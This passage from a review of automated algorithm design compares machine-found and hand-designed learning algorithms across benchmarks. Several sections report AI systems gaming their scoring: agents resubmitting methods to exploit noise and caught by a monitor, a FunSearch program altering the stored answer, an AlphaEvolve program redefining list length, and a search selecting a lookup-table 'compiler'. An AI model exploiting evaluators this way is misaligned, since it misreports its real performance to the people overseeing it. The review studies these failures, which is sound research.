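In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true accuracy and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, measured scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The best of 1,000 candidates then appears about 4.6 points above average, and on average half of that lead is real. In general, the real share is the variance in true accuracy divided by the variance in measured scores. Selection does not inflate the score of a hand-designed baseline that researchers measure once.

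Retesting the winning algorithm with new random seeds removes the luck of a single run. The algorithm may still score well because it happens to suit the tasks used to design it, so the test also needs tasks that the search never used.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this inflation in searches for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition. When the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 competition, every one scored more than 10 points lower. A hand-written scaffold that asks a question five or ten times and takes the most common answer dropped only about 5 points and did better than all the winners. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that affected both kinds of scaffold. The winners' scores on the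 2024 questions also fell when Gideoni and colleagues measured them ten times instead of three.

Measuring every candidate that carefully would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues suggest a cheap first round of measurements for all candidates and more for the best fifth, which they estimate would halve the cost. With this procedure and a stricter way of comparing scores, the search found a scaffold that did about as well as the ten-vote one.

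### Code that has to work on unseen tasks

Goldie and colleagues designed DiscoBench to test transfer. Its tasks come from 14 areas of machine learning, each with a working codebase divided into modules, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the network. Each module has a task in which the agent writes only that module, and each area also has a task in which the agent writes all of them. The agent starts with empty modules that specify only the inputs and outputs. It can run experiments on the design tasks, and after it submits its code, the evaluator uses that code to train new models on datasets the agent has never seen.

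Goldie and colleagues gave three open-weight language models the same agent software and made three attempts per task with each. The hand-designed baseline was the original codebase with its standard modules. They rated the models and the baseline with Elo scores, which come from pairwise comparisons. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Source of the code | Valid submissions | Elo on design tasks | Elo on held-out tasks |
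|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed baseline | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

The baseline was rated higher than all three models on both design tasks and held-out tasks. From design to held-out tasks, its lead grew from 98 to 146 points over DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 181 to 216 over Devstral 2, but shrank from 237 to 213 over GPT-OSS. At these ratings, DeepSeek's code would beat the baseline in about 36% of comparisons on design tasks and 30% on held-out tasks. Each rating has a 95% interval about 40 points wide, so the baseline's lead is much more certain than the change in that lead between the two kinds of task.

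Failed submissions don't explain the result. Goldie and colleagues did not count them as losses to the baseline, and when they repeated the single-module tasks until each model had three valid submissions, no model overtook it. The baseline was not especially strong either, since its standard algorithms were often not the best ones for the datasets. Syntax errors caused many of the failed submissions. Others failed because they hard-coded the dimensions of the design datasets, a simple form of overfitting. When an agent had to write every module at once, only 18% to 41% of its submissions worked.

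DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it could start from the baseline code. On a set of quick tasks, its share of valid submissions rose from 75% to 92%, but many of its algorithms stayed close to the baseline.

In another experiment, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times, using either the same task each time or several different ones. On held-out datasets in familiar areas, the agent's rating was 965 with instructions from one task and 1067 with instructions from 30 tasks. On the design datasets, instructions from five tasks gave the highest rating, 1063, but they gave only 978 on the held-out datasets. Choosing instructions by their ratings on the design datasets would therefore have led to worse performance on the held-out datasets than using the 30-task instructions.

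The three models date from 2025, and Goldie and colleagues chose them for their cost and because other researchers can rerun them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Medals on the problem at hand

Results look much better when agents can work directly on the problem that decides their score. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent system on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The system's entries would have won a medal in 65.3% of the competitions and a gold medal in 34.7%, on average over three runs. They beat the median human entry in 76%.

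Each entry is a program that prepares one competition's data, trains models on it and predicts the answers for the test rows. The agent has not seen the test rows, but it has worked on the same problem for up to 12 hours. A medal therefore shows that the agent can match good human competitors on such problems, not that any part of its program would help with another dataset. Goldie and colleagues also warn that language models' training data may include public solutions to such competitions.

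The comparison with other agent systems is less informative, because Du and colleagues took the rival scores from a leaderboard or from the rivals' own papers. MLEvolve used Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas AIDE, an early rival, scored 17.1% with o1-preview, a much older model. The closest rival used Claude Opus 4.6, had 24 hours per competition and won medals in 63.1% of them, which is within two competitions of MLEvolve's result. Du and colleagues' experiments on a subset of 22 competitions are better evidence for the design, because they kept the language model the same. The system won 18 medals in full and 15 without the part of the search that combines ideas from separate lines of attempts.

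### Improving algorithms that already work

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave the original and rewritten algorithms the same budget for the final run. The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with a working algorithm of a different kind. An agent has four hours on one high-end GPU to rewrite the algorithm, and can check its ideas with a quick approximate score. The researchers keep only the agent's code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the resulting model. They run the original code in the same way.

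The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert them to one scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to the optimum that the new code closes)

One task is pruning, which makes a language model smaller by removing some of its weights. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average error in predicting text, which is 1 for a perfect model. The original algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent reduced this to 16.2. On the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use, the error fell from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero and gives a score of 0.37.

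The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the six systems, at 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent had made the algorithm worse or left no usable model.

Much of the improvement came from a few tasks. Two of the ten tasks, pruning and combining 72 finished image classifiers into one, involve no training in their original form. Agents beat the original in 55 of 58 attempts on these two tasks, but they did worse than the original in 121 of 232 attempts on the eight tasks with training. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers, only two of 29 attempts scored above 0.1, and the better one reached 0.111.

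The largest gains also involved changing the task. The original algorithm for one board puzzle used reinforcement learning. The agents with perfect scores instead generated many boards, computed the best move for each position and trained the model to imitate those moves. This is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, but it works only where a program can already find the best move. Similarly, one of the best pruning results came from training the model further after removing weights. The benchmark allowed both changes, but neither shows that the agent found a better reinforcement learning or pruning algorithm.

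A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 changed only things like training time, learning rate or the choice of saved model. The other 122 also changed how the model learned, for instance through its loss function or update rule, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. But stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference in scores can't all be due to the changes.

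AI4AI-Bench gives the new and original algorithms the same final budget, but it lacks held-out tasks, because the new code runs only on the repository's own model and measure. The agents also had four hours to tune their code for that measure, which the original algorithms did not get. Both conditions favour the agents, so the attempts that scored below the original are more informative than the modest gains.

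### Optimisers after careful tuning

Comparisons between optimisers depend heavily on tuning, because each optimiser works best with a different learning rate. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning language models, Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose quickly at higher rates. Anyone who used AdamW's rate for both would have concluded that Muon was worse. When each optimiser had its own best rate, their loss curves were nearly identical.

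Comparing a well-tuned new optimiser with a poorly tuned AdamW makes the new one look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists claims that Sophia and Muon train twice as fast as AdamW, that SOAP trains 1.4 times as fast, and that Lion outperforms Adam on a wide range of tasks. Lion is the only machine-designed optimiser of the four.

Tests at a single model size or training length can't settle such claims, because the best choice can change with the length of the run, as it did in the example with two weights. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore reports a much larger set of runs. It tunes AdamW, Lion, Muon and SOAP separately for a model with 210 million parameters, and uses six training lengths, from 1 billion to 16.8 billion tokens (pieces of text).

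At larger sizes, newer hand-designed optimisers have a clear advantage over AdamW. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at NVIDIA. They matched typical update sizes across optimisers so that a given learning rate had a similar effect in each. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. They also remained stable when each update used up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW's results got worse.

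Beating AdamW is therefore no longer enough to show that a machine-designed optimiser is better than the best hand-designed one. ELO's version of Celo2 beat Muon only at the smaller sizes. Lion's clearest advantage in language modelling is that it uses less memory.

### Comparing the search methods

Researchers also disagree about which kind of search produces the best algorithms. In a 2025 study of reinforcement learning, Goldie and colleagues replaced one part of an agent's learning algorithm at a time. They trained a neural network to do that part's work, then tried copying it into a second network (distillation) or fitting a formula to its behaviour. They also had the language model o3-mini write code for the part, starting from a known algorithm. The table shows which method did best in four of their comparisons.

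| Part replaced | Best on design tasks | Best on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large changes to the agent's behaviour | trained network and copies | language model's code |
| Optimiser with 8 inputs | language model's code | language model's code |
| Optimiser with 20 inputs and no memory | trained network and copies | trained network and copies |
| Optimiser with 20 inputs and memory | trained network | language model's code |

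The language model couldn't make good use of the 20 inputs. Its code failed badly in the third comparison. It won the fourth on held-out tasks, but with code that was very similar to Adam and didn't use most of the inputs. This suggests that trained networks can use more information but overfit more easily, while code close to an established human algorithm keeps working in new environments.

However, the comparison favored the language model's code. Its learning rates came from tuning the starting algorithm separately in every environment, including the held-out ones, and the trained networks had no equivalent adjustment. Goldie and colleagues also ran each search only once, because of the cost. They tested the results on 16 agents per environment, which measures how much the agents vary but not how much the algorithm would change if they repeated the search.

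Distilling the networks into others of the same size sometimes improved transfer and needed no further experience from the environments. Fitting formulas to the networks worked badly when there were more than a few inputs. Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model first when the part being designed has few inputs, a good algorithm already exists, and tuning is possible in the new environment.

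When a language model writes the code, the rest of the search may matter less than its designers hoped. Gideoni and colleagues compared elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods. In plain sampling, a language model writes many independent programs and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model is shown earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score.

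| Problems | Rival system | Plain sampling matches or wins | Sequential sampling matches or wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| Ten scheduling and routing-style problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Of these, the competitions most resemble designing learning algorithms, and plain sampling did poorly in them. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help with such work, even when those attempts aren't carefully chosen. The mathematical results are uncertain because the researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

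Gideoni and colleagues also found that information from people had a large effect. With expert hints about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in one of three. On another problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all the tested methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Du and colleagues count MLEvolve's entry for this problem among its 11 best results on 15 mathematical tasks, but it improved on AlphaEvolve's value by less than one part in ten billion.

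Which method wins can also depend on the budget. Every search has to divide its proposals between more runs and longer runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run and the same language model. One task, in which higher scores are better, was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud sites.

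| Method | Average score of one run | Best score of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. This may be because keeping the best run favors methods with more variable results. Suppose method A's runs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and method B's average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. A is better on average in a single run, but the best of 40 runs will average about 12.2 for A and 13.3 for B.

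Both rankings are valid, since one applies to a user who can do one run and the other to a user who can do 40. But most papers report one to three runs and name a single winner. The best way to divide a small budget among runs also varied by method. With about 800 proposals on a task that involved scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

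The 40-run column shows only the best run that Oved and colleagues observed, so one lucky run could change the ranking. On another task, the program with the highest score exploited a gap in the evaluator.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

The most direct recent comparison with people is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in smaller language models. Five agents worked on each problem at once and could read each other's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

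Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained a model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good, the expected best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level.

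The scoring rule made it especially useful to be able to revise a method. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closes 40%, 40% and 0% of the distance on three benchmarks scores zero. An agent could notice the weak benchmark and fix its method, but a person with a promising idea had no chance to do so. A method also scored zero if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero under these rules.

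Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One resubmission reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues excluded the attempts they identified as cheating.

The agents' methods worked beyond the benchmarks that guided the search. On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence of real improvement, although these tests compared the methods with an untrained model and not with the human ideas. Most of the methods were variations on known techniques. For example, 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used preference optimisation, the type of training for which DiscoPOP provides a loss.

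Chen and colleagues also tested whether a human-chosen starting point helps. They ran 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Agents in both groups had access to the same survey of published research, so the comparison tests the value of one extra human idea and is only weak evidence about the value of human research in general.

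A separate experiment used a stronger human baseline, Anthropic's training procedure for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent powered by Claude Sonnet 5 started from an early version of that model and tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best model it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples, but it optimised directly for this audit, while Anthropic's procedure also had to serve purposes that the audit did not measure.

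## Which kinds of problem favour automated design?

Machine-designed algorithms did well on small tables and badly on unfamiliar datasets. Some unevenness is unavoidable. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a search algorithm that beats another on some problems must do worse on the rest, if every conceivable problem counts equally. But nobody needs an algorithm for every conceivable problem, so gains are still possible. Whether a computer can find them in a reasonable amount of computing time depends largely on the design tasks and on how long each candidate takes to score.

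### The no-free-lunch theorem

In Wolpert and Macready's model, a problem f gives a score to each of a finite number of possible solutions. An algorithm a tries m different solutions, choosing each one in light of the scores it has seen so far. Let d be the list of those scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any list d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible problem. Any measure of success that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

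Suppose a machine has three settings, left, middle and right, and each either works (1) or fails (0). That makes eight possible problems. An algorithm may test two settings, and it succeeds if at least one of them works. A fixed rule always tests left and then middle. An adaptive rule also tests left first, but then tests middle if left works and right if left fails.

| Left, middle, right | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule | Exactly one end works |
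|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | no |

Both rules succeed on six problems. A failure on the left leaves four possible problems. The middle and the right each work in two of them, so the failure doesn't help in choosing where to look next.

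Now suppose that exactly one end always works, which leaves four problems. If the left end fails, the right end must work, so the adaptive rule succeeds on all four problems and the fixed rule on three. On the four excluded problems, the adaptive rule succeeds on only two and the fixed rule again on three.

Wolpert and Macready describe this as alignment between an algorithm and its problems. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, then

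P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f)

An algorithm does well when it solves the problems that are likely to occur. The adaptive rule solves six of the eight possible problems, so its success rate is 75% when all eight are equally likely, but 100% when only the four with one working end can occur.

Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems are never all equally likely, but they say that structure in the problems justifies choosing an algorithm only if the algorithm reflects that structure. An outer loop can find such an algorithm even when nobody has noticed the structure, because it keeps whichever candidate scores well on a sample of tasks.

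The theorem applies to any algorithm, whether a person or a machine designed it, so it does not favour machines over people. It also applies to the outer loop, which is itself a search. Evolution would do no better than random sampling when averaged over every possible way of scoring candidates.

### How many design tasks are enough?

A regularity found in the design tasks is useful only if later tasks share it. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) assumed that all tasks come from one distribution, which he called the environment. The outer loop uses n tasks, with m examples each, to select the set of solutions that a learner will search on new tasks, such as all the functions a neural network can compute from certain features. If n and m are large enough, then with high probability the average loss of the best solution in that set for each new task is at most ε above the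 average measured loss of the best solution for each design task.

When the outer loop chooses features for a neural network, the number of examples needed per task grows as a + b/n. Here a is the number needed when the right features are already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. If a = 20 and b = 1,000, and we ignore constant factors, the formula gives:

| Design tasks | Examples per task | Total examples |
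|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 |

The total rises even though each task needs fewer examples. The benefit comes later, when a new task needs about 20 examples instead of 1,020. Baxter's bound also requires a number of design tasks proportional to b for the features to work on new tasks, so only the last row would qualify here. He mentions an experiment of this kind in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

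Variety among the design tasks matters because they have to be a fair sample of the later tasks, although the theorem has no separate term for it. A thousand near-copies of one task would represent a much narrower environment. DiscoRL transferred better after training on more varied games, which is consistent with this.

The guarantee covers only the average loss on new tasks, so if that average is 0.05, as many as a tenth of the tasks could still have a loss of 0.5. It also requires far more tasks than successful systems have used. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 130,000 tasks even in the simplest case, whereas Disco57 used 57 and Celo2 used four. The theorem guarantees transfer when there are enough tasks, but it doesn't explain why these systems transferred with so few.

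### When a search pays for itself

Let S be the cost of the search and K the number of later uses. One use costs c_h with the hand-designed baseline and c_g with the generated learner. If both give results of equal quality, the search pays when

S + K·c_g < K·c_h, or K > S / (c_h − c_g)

Automated design is worthwhile only if the number of times the algorithm will be used exceeds the search cost divided by the saving per use. If people would otherwise have to design a new algorithm themselves, the cost of their work should be subtracted from the search cost.

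Comparisons of how much compute optimizers need should include tuning. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes each for Celo2 and AdamW, so including tuning doesn't change that comparison. VeLO sets its own step sizes and needs only one run, so including tuning reduces Celo2's advantage over it.

Scoring candidates usually accounts for most of S, the compute a search uses. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes 167 GPU-hours if each takes one GPU-minute, and ten million GPU-hours if each takes 1,000 GPU-hours. If the resulting algorithm saves 100 GPU-hours per use, it makes up for the smaller search after two uses, but needs more than 100,000 uses to make up for the larger one.

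The price of a GPU-hour doesn't affect this result. Suppose one use costs as much as α evaluations, and the generated learner saves a fraction r of that cost. A search over N candidates then costs N/α uses and saves r of a use each time, so it pays when K > N/(αr). For 10,000 candidates and a saving of 10%:

| Evaluations for the price of one use | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
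| 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 2 |

The last row corresponds to one-minute evaluations and 1,000-hour uses. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) derives a similar condition for agents that learn from small experiments how to configure large ones. If large runs use sufficiently more compute than small ones, the design phase can save compute overall even when there are fewer later tasks than design tasks. For example, if a large run uses 1,000 times as much compute as a small one, 50 design tasks with 100 small runs each use as much as five large runs. Saving one large run on each of six later tasks would more than make up for this.

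### Cheap and reliable scoring

Evaluations that need little compute help only if the score can distinguish good candidates from lucky ones. Averaging several independent measurements divides the noise by the square root of their number, so halving the noise takes four times as many measurements.

The language-model scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues studied typically cost $1 to $10 each to evaluate. They estimate that an earlier system's search cost $300 for about 50 scaffolds. Reducing the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to half a point would require repeating each question more than 60 times, which would cost over 20 times as much as usual. The $300 search would then cost more than $6,000.

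A search can save money by using accurate feedback only when necessary. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) studies optimisation with several sources of feedback that differ in price and bias. The method uses a cheap, somewhat biased source while the remaining error is large, then switches to a better source when the error is small enough for that bias to matter. In an experiment with language models, this cost about $72, compared with about $240 for always using the best source, and reached a similar accuracy. The method requires knowing how biased each source is, but a second version uses occasional checks against a trusted source instead.

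### Many related tasks

Baxter's theorem is a good reason to collect many tasks. A program can generate them almost without limit, as TabPFN's generator of synthetic tables does, but it is harder to tell whether generated tasks resemble the tasks that matter.

When Moudgil and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. VeLO was designed on thousands of tasks, which included ImageNet data and vision transformers. Celo2 was designed on only four tasks, which included neither, and the ImageNet run was 25 times longer than the longest run in Celo2's outer loop.

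This is probably partly because Celo2's hand-written parts leave its network fewer ways to fail on an unfamiliar task. Building human knowledge into the search space can therefore make up for a lack of design tasks, but it also means that people have done more of the design.

### Small tests that predict large results

Suppose a budget covers either 10 full-size evaluations or 10,000 small ones. If the full-size scores are accurate and normally distributed, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the small scores have a correlation of ρ with full-size quality, the candidate with the best small score is on average 3.9ρ standard deviations above the mean. The small evaluations are therefore better when ρ is above about 0.4. Their average gain is 1.9 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.3.

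Celo2's transfer to much larger models is encouraging evidence that such predictions can work, but VeLO's failure on large models is evidence against this.

The correlation may also hold among ordinary candidates but not among those with the highest scores, which are the only ones that matter. The overfitting in the search that produced Lion may be an example. Testing a few leading candidates at an intermediate size, as the Lion search did, helps detect the problem but requires more compute.

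### Weak human theory

Automated design can improve more on existing methods where people don't yet have a good algorithm. Wolpert and Macready cite the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), for which years of research have produced algorithms well matched to the problems researchers care about. In noiseless linear regression, least squares is already the best possible method, so a generated learner can at most equal it. There is no comparable solution for learning to play complex games from reward, and DiscoRL did well there.

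But weak theory makes the search harder to set up, because people need some understanding of a problem to choose the design tasks, the score and the search space. Language models also have less to start from, since they tend to stay close to published methods. Automated design may work best on problems where people know how to measure success but not how to achieve it.

### A search space that contains something better

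A search can find only the algorithms that its search space includes, which is why reformulating a mathematical problem helped every code-evolution method that Gideoni and colleagues tried. But good programs are harder to find in a very large space, as they were for AutoML-Zero. The number of design tasks required by Baxter's bound also grows with the range of possible solutions.

The search may miss a better algorithm even when the space contains one, as happened with RL² on the longest bandit problems. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the space contains nothing better.

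### AutoTTS

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, reduced the computation needed for scoring by recording a model's outputs once and reusing them. Their system, AutoTTS, designs rules for test-time scaling, which means giving a language model more computation while it answers a question. A simple rule is to sample 64 solutions and take the most common answer. A more flexible program, called a controller, can start a new solution, continue an existing one, check its current answer, drop it or stop.

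Zheng and colleagues recorded 128 solutions to each problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with each of four Qwen3 models. They also stored the answer the model would give after every 500 tokens of a solution. The evaluator scores a controller without running the language model, by looking up what each decision would have revealed and how many tokens it would have used.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote one controller in each of five rounds. It could read all the earlier controllers, their scores and logs of their decisions. The five rounds cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. Those figures exclude the recordings, which must have taken about 230 million tokens, judging by the average solution length and the competition's 30 problems. But scoring a single controller live as thoroughly, with 64 repeats at its highest budget, would have taken about 3.7 billion.

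The final controller keeps a running average of its confidence in the leading answer. At its highest budget, each update moves the average 30% of the way towards the latest value. If the average is 0.5 and confidence jumps to 1, the average rises to 0.65, below the 0.97 the controller needs in order to stop. The controller starts new solutions when confidence stalls, gives extra computation to those that agree with the leading answer, and drops a solution only after it has disagreed for several rounds.

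Zheng and colleagues consider this combination hard to reach by intuition, and The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* reports that humans probably wouldn't have designed it. Neither claim has much support, since nobody gave human designers the same recordings and feedback. Running averages are a standard tool, and the agent had working code for three hand-designed methods, along with instructions not to stop on a newly formed consensus or drop solutions too early. The agent's comments describe a limited supply of steps that goes first to the most advanced solutions, but the code contains no such limit.

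The table gives average accuracy on two held-out competitions, with tokens per problem, in thousands, in brackets. ASC is a hand-designed method that samples solutions one at a time until the leading answer seems unlikely to change. The parameter β sets AutoTTS's budget.

| Model size | 64 votes | ASC | AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | AutoTTS, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.2% (914) | 23.2% (617) | 21.8% (254) | 24.6% (481) |
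| 1.7 billion | 34.3% (1,094) | 34.3% (594) | 38.6% (344) | 40.6% (646) |
| 4 billion | 60.1% (1,128) | 60.2% (333) | 59.8% (349) | 60.5% (649) |
| 8 billion | 62.8% (1,196) | 62.8% (486) | 61.1% (379) | 62.7% (711) |

With β = 0.5, AutoTTS used about 70% fewer tokens than 64 votes at the same average accuracy, and about 35% fewer than ASC. Its average accuracy was equal only because of its result on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the other three models, it averaged about one point lower than either method. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ASC was slightly more accurate and used fewer tokens.

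The controller also worked outside the setting it was designed in. On a Llama-based model, with β = 1, it scored 27.2% on one of the competitions, compared with 26.5% for ASC, and used 8% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, with β = 0.5, it scored 41.6%, compared with 41.0% for ASC, and used 19% fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy are small, but they suggest that the controller is not just fitted to one competition.

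The average saving over ASC was about 176,000 tokens per problem. At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, that is 3.5 cents, so the search would pay for itself after about 1,130 problems. Including the $46 cost of the recordings raises that to about 2,440. On the 4-billion model there is no saving, so the search would never pay for itself.

Zheng and colleagues required each controller to set all its internal thresholds from β alone. Without this requirement, average accuracy over the three competitions fell from 53.1% to 49.0% and token use fell by 84%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, but accuracy fell about as much on the design competition (4.5 points) as on the held-out ones (3.2 and 4.6), so the search seems mainly to have produced controllers that trade accuracy for lower token use. Removing the decision logs lowered accuracy to 51.6% and increased token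 use by 43%. Both comparisons appear to rest on one search per version.

A later paper, *From Pareto to Preference* (2026), uses the same kind of recordings and tests each controller with 1,000 random orderings of the solutions. It points out that these orderings are not independent searches. It also distinguishes between the delays calculated from recordings and the time a live batch would take.

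AutoTTS produces a controller that allocates computation but doesn't learn. It starts afresh on every question, so it would fail Kirsch's test. Recordings work here because the controller's choices don't change what the model writes in any solution. An update rule changes the model from the first step, so the gradients in a recorded training run would soon be those of a different model. In reinforcement learning, a new rule also changes the agent's actions and therefore the data it sees.

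The method therefore transfers only to the parts of learning that leave the recorded data unchanged. For example, researchers could use recorded loss curves to score many rules for when to stop training, because a stopping rule doesn't affect the curve before the run stops. More broadly, researchers should do computationally intensive work once and share it between candidates wherever they can separate that work from the candidates' decisions.

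### The evidence for different kinds of problem

In the table below, "strong" means a proof or several groups' results support the answer. "Moderate" means the support comes mainly from the developers or the results are mixed. "Weak" means only one study or a calculation supports the answer.

| Kind of problem | Does it favour automated design? | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions that a computer can check quickly | yes | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improved known results, and simple sampling often did as well | strong, but these aren't learning algorithms |
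| Prediction on small tables | often | TabPFN beat tuned trees on many datasets but lost on most tasks in a clinical comparison | moderate |
| Learning from reward in simulated games | often | DiscoRL did well on held-out games but less well in short runs and with teammates | moderate |
| Optimisers for neural networks | sometimes | Celo2 beat AdamW, but Muon was ahead of ELO's improved version at 1.3 billion parameters | moderate |
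| Correcting known faults in small language models | yes | agents beat human ideas on seven problems, but the people couldn't revise theirs | weak |
| Allocating computation while a model answers | often | AutoTTS saved tokens on average, with most of the gain in accuracy on one model | weak |
| Writing learning code for unseen datasets | not so far | human code outranked that of three 2025 models on DiscoBench | weak |
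| Problems with a known optimal method | no | nothing can beat least squares on noiseless linear regression | strong |
| Algorithms that only very large runs can test | rarely | 10,000 candidates at 1,000 GPU-hours each take ten million GPU-hours | weak |

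## What happens when the search exploits its own scoring?

An outer loop keeps whichever candidate scores highest, even a useless program that scores well only because of a flaw in the evaluator. Longer searches are more likely to hit such a flaw. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a search over 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, while a search over 30,000, as in the search that produced Lion, has a 95% chance.

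Retesting the winning algorithm exposes a lucky score, but an algorithm that exploits the scoring usually earns the same high score every time. In an evolutionary search, that algorithm also becomes a parent, so its descendants can take over the population.

### Exploits, overfitting and bad measures

People use the term "reward hacking" for several failures that need different remedies. In the simplest case, a candidate exploits the evaluator's code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' accounts of such cases, including one from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch. The evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer, and one program altered the stored answer in memory to make it easier to match. Other programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an AlphaEvolve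 experiment in which a program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

Overfitting can happen even when the evaluator works correctly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build a C compiler. One search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that just looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

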